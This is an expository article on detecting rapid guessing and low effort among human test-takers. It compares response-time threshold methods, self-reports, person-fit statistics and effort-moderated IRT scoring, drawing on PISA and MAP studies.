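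Researchers can adapt the method to questions whose answers people can't guess. In *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?*, researchers set the threshold for two simulation-based NAEP tasks by looking at the distribution of response times together with the accuracy at each time. The chance of guessing a written answer correctly can be zero, so a cluster of very fast answers that are almost all wrong suggests rapid guessing.

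### The most informative split

Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, proposed a method that does not assume bell curves or guessing at the chance rate. They try every possible time threshold and choose the one that makes speed most useful for predicting whether an answer is right.

To measure this, they use entropy, which is the uncertainty about an outcome. If a share p of answers is right, the entropy is

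H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when half of the answers are right, because we then have no idea whether a given answer will be, and 0 when all of them are right or all are wrong. Splitting answers into fast and slow groups usually reduces the uncertainty. The reduction is the mutual information:

I = H(all) − [share fast × H(fast) + share slow × H(slow)]

Suppose an item has 1,000 answers: 100 rapid guesses, 25% of them correct, and 900 real attempts, 70% of them correct. A threshold that separates the two groups perfectly reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct the most, by 0.055 bits. A lower threshold that catches only half of the guesses reduces it by 0.026 bits, because the other guesses remain mixed in with the slow answers. A higher threshold that catches every guess but also 200 real attempts reduces it by 0.015 bits.

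The method has three versions. The first uses a single threshold and considers whether each answer was right. The second uses two thresholds, in case the examinees fall into three groups. The third uses a single threshold and considers which option each person chose, so it can detect a preference for the middle options even when people who guess are right as often as people who try. This version also works on questionnaires, which have no right answers.

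Holopainen and colleagues tried the methods on 98 multiple-choice mathematics items that Finnish students took in PISA 2022. The cumulative-accuracy method gave a threshold for 64 items and the log-normal mixture for 68, while the mutual-information methods gave one for every item. The thresholds were not always sensible. The table shows the thresholds, in seconds, for three items that the researchers chose to illustrate the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

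| Method | Item MA131Q02 | Item MA144Q01 | Item MA147Q04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, right or wrong | 5 | 52 | 102 |
| Mutual information, option chosen | 45 | 14 | 102 |
| Mutual information, lower of two thresholds | 132 | 51 | 7 |
| Cumulative accuracy | none | 66 | 159 |
| Log-normal mixture | 6 | 17 | none |
| *Median response time* | *39* | *58* | *40* |

A threshold of 159 seconds on an item with a median response time of 40 seconds would class more than half of the students as rapid guessers. Each version of the mutual-information method gave a plausible threshold for one of these three items and implausible thresholds for the other two. Students got only 30% to 32% of these items right, so trying did not raise accuracy much above chance, and response times were little help in identifying who was guessing. An analyst still has to decide which thresholds make sense, which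 limits the advantage of having one for every item.

The method makes its worst errors when stronger students work more slowly on a hard item. Weak students who try then answer quickly and are usually wrong, while strong students take longer and are right more often. The most informative split may therefore separate weak students from strong ones, leaving the guessers in the fast group with the weak students who tried. The risk is small on easier items, where real attempts succeed much more often than guesses.

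### How many guesses a threshold misses

Whichever method researchers use, some rapid guesses will take longer than the threshold and some real attempts will be faster. Researchers can't count these errors in ordinary test data because they don't know which answers were guesses. In their misclassification study, Holopainen and colleagues therefore simulated response times and answers for thousands of combinations of item difficulty, sample size and other conditions, 100 times each. They then compared how the thresholds classified each answer with its true type.

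They simulated two kinds of rapid guess, using data from a vocabulary test that 6,664 students took. Thoughtless guesses typically took about a tenth of a second, and guesses after a quick glance took about two-thirds of a second. Real attempts typically took 1.8 seconds. The table gives the errors when 10% of all answers were rapid guesses, counting only cases where the method gave a usable threshold.

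| Threshold | Thoughtless guesses missed | Guesses after a glance missed | Real attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 13% | 56% | under 1% |
| Log-normal mixture | 17% | 67% | about 0.1% |
| Cumulative accuracy | 26% | 59% | about 2% |

The mixture method came closest to the best possible threshold overall, and it almost never flagged a real attempt. But it missed two-thirds of the guesses made after a glance, and even the best possible threshold missed more than half of them. The cumulative-accuracy method set a threshold in about 14% of cases with no rapid guessing.

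The comparison favours the mixture method because Holopainen and colleagues generated the response times from two log-normal distributions, as that method assumes. Their simulated guesses also varied so much in speed that a quarter of the guesses after a glance took longer than the typical real attempt, and no time threshold could catch those. They question whether such slow answers should count as rapid guesses. Real attempts on school tests take much longer than 1.8 seconds, which may make them easier to separate from guesses.

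In an earlier study, the group measured how fast real test-takers could make a simple choice in a separate task. It treated any test answer given about that quickly as too fast to have been thought through. By this standard, the methods misclassified between 8% and 16% of answers. The standard probably identified only thoughtless guesses, so some answers counted as real attempts may have been guesses made after a glance at the question.

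Missed guesses distort scores because they are still treated as evidence of ability. The examinee described earlier, who clicks through 10 of 40 items and gets 70% right when she tries, has a true RTE of 0.75. If the threshold misses six of her ten guesses, her measured RTE is 0.90 and she passes the filter. Excluding the four detected guesses raises her expected score from 59% to 62.5%, only a third of the way to 70%. Holopainen and colleagues cite research in which missed guesses also bias estimates of item difficulty.

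Wrongly flagging real attempts does a different kind of harm. Suppose another examinee tries on every item, gets 28 of 40 right and answers five easy ones correctly but very quickly. If the threshold flags those five answers, her RTE is 0.875 and a 0.90 filter removes her. If researchers keep her but drop the five answers, her score falls from 70% to 66%. Scoring with item response theory reduces this distortion because it accounts for how easy the dropped items were.

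### Evidence that fast answers are guesses

Wise (2015) brought together the evidence that fast answers are a sign of low effort. Answers faster than the threshold are correct about as often as random guesses. People with low RTE also tend to report less effort, and their answers fit the usual pattern less well, such as by missing easy items and getting hard ones right. RTE is also highly consistent across a test, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1, so people who guess rapidly on one set of items tend to do so on others.

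The accuracy evidence is the most direct, but its strength depends on how researchers set the threshold. If they set it from a gap in response times, then finding that the fast answers are right 25% of the time is new evidence of guessing. If they used the cumulative-accuracy method, the fast answers are right at the chance rate by construction, so the match isn't evidence of guessing. Accuracy well away from chance doesn't rule out guessing, because guessers have favourite options. In the study with the simple-choice task, which used yes-or-no items, groups of rapid guessers were right between 38% and 62% of the time, depending on their language and the type of item.

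Wise also found that RTE is only weakly related to academic ability, which matters because a measure of effort should not simply measure knowledge. This finding is more disputed. Meyer and colleagues showed, for a sample question, that the very fast answers came from students in the bottom third by total score. Weaker students could be guessing more, but guessing also lowers the total score, so guessers would end up in the bottom third even if they knew as much as everyone else. A fair test needs a measure of ability from another occasion when the students tried.

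Researchers who build engagement into their scoring models often expect a stronger relationship between engagement and ability. Ulitzsch and colleagues (2020), for example, assumed a correlation of 0.55 in a simulation. Test-takers who glance at an item before guessing would produce such a relationship, because people who know less will more often see that they can't do the item.

### The same answer under different rules

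Meyer and colleagues count a four-second answer in their quantum computing survey as a rapid guess, while Woollaston and colleagues count one in their grammar app as a sign that the student is trying. Both may be right, because a question about quantum circuits takes longer to read than a sentence with one missing word.

Thresholds borrowed from elsewhere would have worked poorly on the app data. The median multiple-choice answer that Woollaston and colleagues kept took 3.6 seconds. A 5-second threshold would have discarded more than half of the answers they kept and about two-thirds of all multiple-choice answers. Most of the kept answers were clearly not guesses, since students got 77% right on the first try. Even if every answer slower than the median was right, more than half of the faster ones must have been right too, which is about twice the chance rate. The 10% rule would instead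 have kept some guesses. The average time was under 5 seconds, so the threshold would have been about half a second, half as long as the one Woollaston and colleagues found.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to the people it flags. If a flag leads a proctor to speak to a pupil or a school to cancel a score, wrongly flagging someone who works quickly harms them, so a low threshold such as 10% of the average time is safer. If researchers only want to estimate how a large group would do when trying, losing a few answers from fast workers matters less than missing many guesses, so 20% or 30% may be better.

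## Disengagement that fast answers do not reveal

A time threshold only catches people who answer too fast. The table compares five examinees who would each score 70% on a 40-item multiple-choice test if they tried. The half-hearted examinee reads each question but takes the first option that looks plausible, which I assume lowers her score to 55%.

| What the examinee does | Expected score | RTE |
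|---|---|---|
| Tries on every item | 70% | 1.00 |
| Clicks through 10 items without reading them | 59% | 0.75 |
| Waits 20 seconds before guessing on 10 items | 59% | 1.00 |
| Makes a half-hearted attempt at all 40 items | 55% | 1.00 |
| Tries on 30 items, then stops | 53% | 1.00 |

The last three examinees in the table lose at least as many points as the one who clicks, and a filter with an RTE threshold of 0.90 keeps all three. The examinee who stops has a perfect RTE because the table follows the OECD's *How much effort did students invest in the PISA test?*, which excludes unanswered items at the end of a session from the calculation.

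Half-hearted attempts are the hardest to detect because they can't be identified from a single answer. One option is to measure the time spent on answers that pass the threshold. *Student characteristics and effort during test taking* (2024), a study of 13,791 Dutch 9th-graders, uses two measures of effort: whether an answer counts as solution behavior and, if it does, how long it took. The second measure can pick up a cursory attempt, but it also makes a fluent student appear to try less than a slow one. In *Test-Taking Effort as a Predictor of Performance in Low-Stakes Tests*, Silm, Must and Täht (2013) found that 327 undergraduates spent slightly less time on wrong answers than on right ones. Cursory attempts would produce that difference, but so would a few rapid guesses among the wrong answers.

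### Idling

An examinee is idling if she has an item open but isn't working on it. Bulut, Liu and Bulut (2026), in *Disengagement matters*, looked for idling among 27,556 American pupils in grades 5 to 8 who took a reading test. The test had 120 short multiple-choice items on skills such as recognising words and matching synonyms, with a limit of 10 seconds per item.

The researchers classed an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than 20% of the item's median response time, and as idle if it took more than 180%. For an item with a median of 3 seconds, the cutoffs would be 0.6 and 5.4 seconds. Under 2% of answers were rapid guesses and under 5% were idle. The researchers used the categories mainly to score the test with a nested logit model, which treats them as different kinds of response.

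Idling matters most when a test has a time limit. Pupils who daydream early on may have to rush the last items or may never reach them. Some rapid guesses at the end of a timed test may therefore come from pupils who idled earlier and are trying to finish.

The 5% figure probably includes many pupils who were trying. The threshold for a rapid guess is a fifth of the median response time, while the threshold for idling is less than twice the median. If the logarithms of response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35, nearly 5% of answers will pass the idle threshold even if nobody idles, and almost none will fall below the rapid-guess threshold. In a test of quick word recognition, a pupil who takes six seconds may just be a weak reader. The method can also miss idling, because the idle threshold falls after the 10-second limit on any item with a median above 5.6 seconds.

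Bulut and colleagues also sorted the pupils into groups by behavior, and the best solution had three. All three groups mostly answered at a normal pace, but one also made many rapid guesses and another gave many idle answers. Estimated reading ability was highest in the third group, lower in the idle group, and lowest in the rapid-guessing group. The idle group's result fits both explanations, because daydreaming lowers scores and weak readers are slow.

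Researchers can compare the accuracy of rapid guesses with the chance rate, but they have no such benchmark for answers given after idle time. Someone who looks out of the window for a minute may then read the question and answer it properly. Her answer is good evidence of what she knows, although her response time is not.

### Skipped questions and empty answers

Examinees who skip an item may be unwilling or unable to answer it. This ambiguity matters most for questions that require a written answer, because examinees who are stuck can't guess between options. In PISA, students can also give up near the end of a session without lowering their RTE or their score. The OECD counts the unanswered items after a student's last answer as not reached, and scores the student as if she had never received them.

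In 2018, students in OECD countries left an average of 4% of mathematics and science items unreached. The share was over 15% in Peru, Panama and Argentina, and 0.1% in Viet Nam. Lack of time probably explains only part of this, since nine in ten students in OECD countries finished the first hour-long section within 52 minutes.

Other people write nonsense or only a couple of words. A person reading the answers can often spot these, although a short answer may also be all that a weak student can manage. Ivanova and Michaelides (2023), in *Measuring Test-Taking Effort on Constructed-Response Items*, tested an automatic method on data from Spain's PISA 2018 reading test. The OECD had at first withheld these data because some students, concentrated in a small number of schools, seemed not to have taken the test seriously.

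For each item that required students to produce their own answer, the researchers recorded the time spent and the number of actions, such as clicks and key presses. They flagged an answer if it fell below 10% of the average on one measure or the other, and compared four rules:

| Rule for flagging an answer | Answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Fewer |
| Too few actions | More |
| Either | More |
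| Both | Fewer |

Counting actions flagged more answers than response time did, but on some items it probably also flagged more students who were trying. If the average student makes 150 key presses and the correct answer is "in 1912", a student who types only that will fall below the threshold of 15 key presses. Ivanova and Michaelides concluded that response time was the more valid measure, but it does not detect a student who stares at the question for a minute and then types "don't know".

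### Asking people how hard they tried

Self-reports could in principle detect every kind of disengagement, since examinees know when they didn't try hard. But researchers usually ask about effort only once, at the end of the test, so a student who tried hard on 30 items and gave up on the last 10 has to describe both with a single rating. A student who clicked through the test may also click through the questions about effort.

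PISA uses an effort thermometer, on which students rate from 1 to 10 the effort they made and the effort they would have made if the test had counted towards their grades. One reason to distrust the gap between the two ratings is that students in the German experiment described earlier reported a gap whatever the stakes. Another is that the gap and the ratings can rank groups differently. In most countries boys reported less effort than girls, but more girls than boys said that they would have worked harder for a grade. Boys gave lower ratings for both the real test and the imagined one.

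Students' ratings on the effort thermometer also don't match their response times. The OECD calculated RTE for each country that gave the test on computer, with a threshold of five seconds on mathematics and science items, and found no apparent relation to students' ratings. Denmark had one of the highest shares of students who spent at least five seconds on every item, but also one of the highest shares who said they would have tried harder for a grade, at over three-quarters. The OECD suggests that some students may make little effort without falling below the threshold, or that the ratings may not reflect real effort. We can't tell which from country averages, because students in different countries may also use the scale differently.

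The two measures agree a little better when researchers compare individuals. Akhtar and Firdiyanti, in *Test-taking motivation and performance* (2023), gave 1,614 people a low-stakes test of cognitive ability and found a correlation of 0.28 between self-reported effort and RTE, so each measure accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Several earlier studies also found low correlations. Part of the reason may be that most people on most tests have an RTE of 1 or close to it, which leaves little variation for the ratings to correlate with.

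Akhtar and Firdiyanti recommend RTE for motivation filtering, partly because it predicted test scores better than self-reports did. According to Ivanova and Michaelides, a 2020 meta-analysis by Silm, Pedaste and Täht found that effort correlated moderately to strongly with performance, depending on the measure of effort. Silm, Must and Täht had found a correlation of 0.71 between RTE and scores in a sample of undergraduates.

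However, a strong correlation with scores is not good evidence that a measure captures effort. Each rapid guess lowers a person's RTE and usually their score, so the two would correlate even if RTE detected no other kind of low effort. Self-reports have a similar problem, since Bates's experiments suggested that people who found a test easy tend to remember trying hard. In Akhtar and Firdiyanti's study, the best predictor of self-reported effort was how well people expected to do, while the best predictor of RTE was test anxiety. The two measures seem to pick up different things, and a low value on either is a reason to look more closely at a person's answers.

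### Falling accuracy as a test goes on

Students' knowledge changes little during a two-hour test, so if they get fewer questions right late in the test than early on, they may have stopped trying as hard. The comparison is fair only if the early and late questions are equally difficult, so PISA gives different students the same questions in different positions.

The OECD compared accuracy in mathematics and science between the first and second hours of the 2018 test. No country that tested on computer did significantly better in the second hour. In seven countries and economies, including Australia, Norway and Uruguay, the share of correct answers fell by more than three percentage points. Countries' declines in 2015 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.65, so they are not just noise. The declines were almost unrelated to countries' overall performance and only weakly related to how many students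 said they would have tried harder for a grade.

A student who is trying as hard as ever can still get tired and make mistakes, so a decline in accuracy may reflect fatigue as well as falling motivation. Practice can offset the decline. Students worked faster in the second hour and left fewer items unreached (3% compared with 5%), which the OECD attributes to their getting used to the software. A student who never tried may show no decline, because her accuracy was low from the start.

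Rapid guessing late in a test may also reflect tiredness. In *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019) gave 401 German pupils in grades 5 and 6 an untimed science test with 36 multiple-choice items. They varied the order of the items so that the late ones were not simply the hardest. They classed an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than 15% of the item's average time, which was 5.6 seconds for a typical item.

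They then fitted a model that grouped pupils by when rapid guessing became common. It put 57% of pupils in a group that did not guess rapidly and 24% in a group whose rapid guessing started late in the test. The rest fell into three groups of 5% to 8% each, whose rapid guessing started early, started around the middle or was occasional throughout. Since nobody was short of time, the late guessers can't have been rushing to finish.

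Pupils who began guessing early more often attended schools outside the academic track, and they tended to do worse on a working-memory test that required them to repeat strings of digits backwards. Pupils with above-average working memory guessed about as rarely as average pupils, so mainly those with below-average working memory guessed more. The researchers also asked pupils after every item how much they had enjoyed it. Those whose enjoyment fell fastest guessed more, but the evidence that they began earlier fell just short of statistical significance once the analysis controlled for the other characteristics.

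These results bear on the dispute over whether rapid guessers know less. German schools assign pupils to tracks largely on their earlier performance, so school track is a measure of ability that doesn't depend on whether pupils tried on this test. School track was the strongest predictor of rapid guessing, though pupils in the two tracks may also differ in how much they care about tests. The cognitive tests are weaker evidence because pupils took them in the same session, and those who didn't care about the science test may not have cared about the others either.

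### Answer patterns that don't fit

Person-fit statistics measure how well someone's pattern of right and wrong answers matches an IRT model. Suppose the model gives an examinee a 95% chance of getting the easiest of five items right and chances of 85%, 60%, 35% and 20% on the others. The probability that she gets exactly the three easiest right is about 25%. The probability that she gets exactly the three hardest right is about 0.03%, about 800 times lower, although both patterns have three correct answers. A person-fit statistic would flag the second pattern.

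Random clicking can produce such patterns because a click is as likely to be right on a hard item as on an easy one. The statistic does not use response times, so it can also flag someone who waits before guessing. But many other things can make a pattern look odd, according to the NCME slides. A pupil may have missed the lessons on fractions, copied a neighbour's answers to the hard questions or made careless slips on the easy ones.

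Some disengaged people also fit the model well. Someone who clicks at random through a whole four-option test gets about a quarter of the items right at every level of difficulty, and the model predicts almost the same result for a very weak student who is trying. Someone who is equally half-hearted on every item may look like an ordinary student with less ability. Person-fit statistics are therefore most useful for detecting people who try on some items and guess on others.

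On a computer-adaptive test, a share of correct answers well below 50% can also be a sign of disengagement, because the software usually chooses items that the examinee has about a 50% chance of getting right. According to the NCME slides, low effort is only one possible cause of such a result.

### Attention checks and long runs of the same answer

Survey researchers also have disengaged participants, but their questions usually have no right answer. They call the problem careless responding. One way to detect it is an attention check, an item whose correct response is obvious to anyone who reads it, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree". Someone who clicks at random among five options passes one such check 20% of the time and passes both of two checks 4% of the time.

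Passing an attention check shows only that the person read that question. People who take many online surveys learn to look out for these checks, and a participant can read well enough to pass them without thinking about the other questions. A careful participant can fail one by accident, so excluding everyone who fails a single check will remove some people who were trying.

Another sign is a long run of identical answers, which survey researchers call straightlining. The long-string index is the length of the longest such run, so someone who picks the first option on 20 statements in a row has an index of 20. The index misses people who click at random among four options, because they rarely give the same answer more than a few times in a row. It can also flag people who sincerely agree with everything. To tell them from careless respondents, researchers include statements with opposite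 meanings, such as "I enjoy mathematics" and "I find mathematics dull", and check whether a person agrees with both.

The 2018 PISA reading test included a section that worked rather like a series of attention checks. Students had to say whether each of 21 or 22 short sentences made sense, such as "The red car has a flat tyre" or "The window sang the song loudly". On average across OECD countries, 1.5% of students gave the same answer to every sentence.

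Weak readers might do this because they misunderstood the sentences, so the OECD looked separately at students who did well on the next part of the reading test. Only 0.5% of them had given identical answers throughout, but close to 6% had in Kazakhstan and 5% in the Dominican Republic. Even good readers may have misread the instructions, or thought that a grammatical sentence about a singing window made sense. The section lasted only three minutes, and students who didn't take it seriously may have worked properly afterwards.

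Indices like these describe a person's answers as a whole and usually can't identify which ones were careless. Response times can in principle identify them, but the NCME slides note that survey response times often lack the two separate peaks that make rapid guesses easy to find in tests. The slides recommend using response times together with the other signs.

### Not turning up

People who skip a test leave no response times or answers to examine. A university can still use information it already has to compare them with the students who took the test. In the US, this may include scores on the SAT, a college admission test.

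If the students who skipped the test had about the same SAT scores as those who came, low motivation would be a more likely reason for their absence than weaker academic ability on entry, though some students are ill or have to work that day. Even then, the university might not be able to ignore the missing students, because most students take the SAT before they enrol, and those who avoid a test of what the university taught them may also have skipped some of the teaching.

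## Correcting scores for rapid guessing

Motivation filtering, the simplest correction for rapid guessing, drops students who guessed through much of the test and averages the scores of the rest. That average is right only if the dropped students know about as much as those who remain. A university can check this first by comparing the two groups' SAT scores.

### Removing whole examinees

Suppose 1,000 students take a test of four-option items. Of these, 800 try throughout and get 70% right, while the other 200 guess rapidly on half of the items. The table shows the group's average score if the guessers could also have got 70% right by trying, and if they could have got only 50% right.

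| | Guessers know as much | Guessers know less |
|---|---|---|
| Average if everyone had tried | 70% | 66% |
| Average as scored | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Average without the 200 guessers | 70% | 70% |
| Average without the rapid guesses | 70% | 66% |

Filtering gives the right average in the first case but one that is 4 points too high in the second, a bigger error than the 2.5 points from the guessing itself. The second case is a real possibility, since the study by Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy found that German pupils outside the academic track were more likely to start guessing early.

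A higher average after filtering doesn't show that the filter worked, because the average rises whether or not it did. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies that found such a rise. It also describes a 2017 study by Rios and colleagues, in which a group's average fell by about 0.20 standard deviations once low-effort answers made up more than 6.25% of all answers on an easy test, or 12.5% on a moderately difficult or difficult one. Low effort lowers scores more on easy tests because examinees would otherwise have answered more questions correctly.

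According to Bulut and colleagues, the 2017 study recommended removing individual answers rather than whole examinees in most cases, because this requires weaker assumptions. In the last row of the table, only the rapid guesses are removed, so the weaker students still count towards the average, and their other answers show what they know.

Filtering also discards a lot of genuine work. Wise and Kingsbury (2015), in *Modeling Student Test-Taking Motivation in the Context of an Adaptive Achievement Test*, analysed the answers of 285,230 American students in grades 2 to 12 who took the MAP mathematics test. Even after a student's sixth rapid guess, 67% of the answers that followed showed solution behavior, and 53% of those were right, compared with 22% of the rapid guesses. A filter would remove all of these answers. This has little effect on a state average, since only 2% of students had an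 RTE below 0.90, but it leaves teachers without a score for those students.

### Removing only the guesses

Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced a way of scoring that keeps the examinee and ignores her rapid guesses. Their effort-moderated model gives each item two curves and uses the response time to choose between them:

P_ij = SB_ij × [c_i + (1 − c_i) × e^(Da_i(θ_j − b_i)) / (1 + e^(Da_i(θ_j − b_i)))] + (1 − SB_ij) × 1/h_i

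P_ij is the probability that examinee j gets item i right, and h_i is the number of options. SB_ij is the code from the RTE calculation, which is 1 for solution behavior and 0 for a rapid guess. For solution behavior, the second term is zero and P_ij follows the usual three-parameter curve, which rises with ability. For a rapid guess, the first term is zero and P_ij is 1/h_i, or 25% for four options, at every level of ability.

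If the scoring model gives a rapid guess the same chance of being correct at every ability, the guess has no influence on the ability estimate. The software calculates the probability of a whole set of answers at a given ability by multiplying the probabilities of the single answers, and the estimate is the ability with the highest product. A wrong rapid guess on a four-option item multiplies the product by 0.75 at every ability, so the same ability still has the highest one. The software can therefore skip the answer and get the same estimate.

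The model only requires that strong and weak examinees have the same chance of guessing right, so the constant doesn't have to be correct. Wise and Kingsbury's version of the formula divides by the number of wrong options instead of all the options, which would make a random click on a four-option item right a third of the time, but this doesn't change any score. Rapid guessers' preference for the middle options doesn't matter either.

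The table shows three ways of handling rapid guesses for the examinee who clicks through 10 of 40 items and gets 70% right when she tries. For each, it gives her expected score and the ability estimate that score would produce if all 40 items had the curve given at the start, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Treatment of the 10 rapid guesses | Expected score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Score them like other answers | 23.5 of 40, or 58.75% | −0.12 |
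| Count them all as wrong | 21 of 40, or 52.5% | −0.32 |
| Leave them out | 21 of 30, or 70% | +0.24 |

Leaving the guesses out recovers the 70% and moves her from about the 45th percentile to the 59th. Counting them as wrong makes sense only if she would have got all ten wrong anyway. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* describes these two treatments as the extremes, with any other treatment falling between them.

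Her estimate is less precise than if she had tried on every item. Its standard error, the typical size of the error, is about 0.27 with 30 genuine answers and 0.24 with 40.

### Tests on real and simulated examinees

Wise and DeMars compared their effort-moderated model with the standard three-parameter model on real and simulated data that included rapid guessing. Their model fitted the data better, estimated the items' properties more accurately, and produced ability estimates that agreed more closely with other measures of what the examinees knew. The last result is the most persuasive, because a model can fit the answers well and still estimate ability poorly.

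Wise and Kingsbury checked the model's assumption that rapid guesses carry no information about ability. They divided the 9th-graders into five equal groups by the software's starting estimate of their mathematics level, made before any guessing could affect it. Rapid guesses were right 23% of the time in the lowest and highest groups and 22% of the time in the other three. Nearly all items had five options, so random clicking would be right about 20% of the time.

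They then simulated the test to see how well the scoring recovers a known ability. To make the guessing realistic, they copied the positions of rapid guesses from real students. On the MAP scale, 10 points equal one logit, the unit of ability in their model. A student with a 50% chance of answering an item correctly would have a 73% chance if her ability were one logit higher. The table shows how far the average score fell below the true level and how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true level, which should be 95% of the time.

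| RTE | Points too low, ordinary scoring | Points too low, effort-moderated | Intervals containing the true level, ordinary | Intervals containing the true level, effort-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 94% | 95% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 85% | 95% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| Below 0.50 | 16.1 | −0.1 | 16% | 95% |

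Ordinary scoring gives a standard error of about 3 points in every row, however much the student guessed, so the least trustworthy scores look as precise as the others. With effort-moderated scoring, the standard error is 3.0 points in the top row and 5.4 in the bottom row.

These simulated students behaved as the model assumes, including trying on every item they did not guess on, but real students may not. Wise and Kingsbury's main evidence that real students do try on those items is that slower answers were right 52% of the time overall, and about as often after a student had started to guess. But MAP is adaptive, so a student who tried only half-heartedly on each item would get easier items and also end up near 50%.

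Wise and Kingsbury's second check is better. They measured how much effort-moderated scoring raised the scores of real and simulated students at each level of RTE. If the real students had also been careless on their slower answers, the correction would have raised their scores less than the simulated students' scores, but it raised them slightly more. However, each simulated student's true ability came from a real student's earlier MAP result, so the check would miss a student who is half-hearted on every test.

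*Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments* (DeMars, 2007) provides evidence against the assumption. University students took eight tests over four weeks and got course points for finishing them, whatever their scores. DeMars varied the order of the tests to compare results on the same test from different weeks. Students made fewer rapid guesses and scored higher in the first week than in the fourth. The score gap shrank under effort-moderated scoring, and shrank further when she also removed students who had guessed rapidly on five or more of a test's 30 items.

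Dropping the rapid guesses should have been enough if they had been the only problem. The further change suggests that the heavy guessers' slower answers were also poor, either because these students were not trying properly or because some of those answers were guesses that took longer than the threshold. Alternatively, the filter may have removed more weak students from the fourth week than from the first, which would raise the fourth week's average without correcting anything.

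Rios and Soland (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Noneffortful Responses on Individual-Level Scores*, studied decisions about individual students, such as who needs extra teaching. When 10% of answers were given without effort, ordinary scoring misestimated the ability of the students who gave them by up to 0.15 standard deviations on average and misclassified up to 7% of those students. Effort-moderated scoring reduced both errors. It worked less well when the data violated its assumptions, but still better than ordinary scoring.

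### Adaptive tests that follow the guesses

On an adaptive test, rapid guesses also affect which items come next. Wise and Kingsbury describe a student who answered five items properly, guessed on nearly all of the next 25 and then started trying again. The software had scored the wrong guesses as real attempts, so it was now giving items about four logits too easy for the student. The student got nearly all of them right, which revealed little about their ability, because almost anyone at that level would have.

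Effort-moderated scoring can't fix this afterwards, because students never saw the useful questions. Wise and Kingsbury therefore simulated a test that leaves its running estimate unchanged after each rapid guess. The standard error fell only slightly for most students, but for three simulated students who guessed on more than 80% of the test, it fell from 37, 40 and 56 points to 11, 13 and 14.

An older family of models assumes that an examinee who stops trying never starts again, so the software only has to find the item where she stopped. In the MAP data, however, 81% of the answers after a student's first rapid guess were solution behavior. Effort-moderated scoring avoids this problem by classifying each answer separately.

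### Guessing on the questions one can't do

Leaving out rapid guesses can also make a score too high. Suppose the examinee guesses on ten items because she can see at a glance that she has little idea how to do them. With effort on every item, she would have got 80% of the other 30 right and 40% of these ten, which is 70% of the whole test. Her ordinary score is about 66%, and her score without the guesses is 80%. The correction replaces a score about 4 points too low with one 10 points too high.

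The remaining error depends on why she couldn't do the ten items. If they are hard for everyone, IRT largely removes it, because it accounts for item difficulty and gives less credit for 80% on the easier items. If they are hard only for her, perhaps because she missed the lessons on fractions, the item properties don't reflect this, and the software estimates her ability as if it were the same on fractions as on everything else.

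Wise and Kingsbury tested whether students guess more often on harder items. For each student with an RTE below 0.90, they calculated the correlation between an item's difficulty and whether the student guessed on it. The average was −0.05, and they concluded that the two were unrelated. But their test was adaptive, which makes such a relationship hard to detect. An adaptive test seldom gives students items far above their ability, and it gives easier items after a series of wrong answers, so a student who keeps guessing will be guessing on easy items. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, cite several studies that found more rapid guessing on difficult items and among less able test-takers.

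This kind of guessing can also distort the estimates of the items' properties. If weak examinees click past an item, most of the remaining answers come from strong ones, and the item may look easier than it is. The model can allow for examinees' general ability, but not for their skipping the item because they couldn't do it. *Enhancing Effort-Moderated Item Response Theory Models by Evaluating a Two-Step Estimation Method* (2024) tested a remedy that Rios and Soland had proposed. The first step estimates the items' properties using only examinees who never guessed rapidly, and the second uses those properties to score everyone. In simulations, the two-step version gave more accurate results than the original model, including when examinees guessed on difficult items. The method needs enough examinees who never guess rapidly, which a small trial or a school with poorly motivated students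 may not have.

### Estimating engagement and ability together

Effort-moderated scoring ignores answers faster than a preset time threshold and counts all others in full, even when the difference in response time is tiny. In 2015, Wang and Xu proposed a model that doesn't need a threshold. It assumes that each answer is either a rapid guess or solution behavior, and calculates the probability of each from the response time and whether the answer was right.

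Welling and colleagues simulated data from this model. In their simulation, rapid guesses typically took 3.5 seconds and real attempts at an average item 27 seconds, and the logarithms of both times were normally distributed. Suppose that 10% of answers are guesses, that guesses are right 25% of the time and that this examinee's real attempts are right 70% of the time. An answer that took 5 seconds is then almost certainly a guess. One that took 12 seconds is unusually slow for a guess and unusually fast for a real attempt. The probability that it was a guess is about 9% if it is right and about 40% if it is wrong. The wrong answer therefore lowers the ability estimate, but by less than if it were certain that the examinee had tried.

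The model also estimates each person's ability, working speed and tendency to engage, and how these relate across people. It can therefore treat quick answers from someone who works fast on every item as genuine attempts, whereas a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to everyone. Ulitzsch, von Davier and Pohl (2020) extended this approach to items that disengaged examinees leave unanswered.

Some models of this type can detect disengaged answers that are too slow for an ordinary threshold to catch. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* used one to sort answers into engaged and disengaged classes. Answers in the disengaged class took 14 seconds on average and were right 19% of the time, compared with 30 seconds and 60% in the engaged class. It is harder to be sure that these slower answers were really disengaged. The average estimated probability of an engaged answer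 was 98% for one item and only 44% for another. The second item may have bored people, or it may have been so hard that people who tried gave quick wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler joint model that keeps the thresholds. It estimates each examinee's tendency to try from which items she really attempted, and her ability from whether she got those items right. It also estimates how strongly the two are correlated among all examinees, and uses that correlation to adjust each person's score.

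The adjustment can be large. The table shows roughly where a joint model would place the examinee whose 30 genuine answers give an ability estimate of 0.24, if her tendency to try were 1.5 standard deviations below average.

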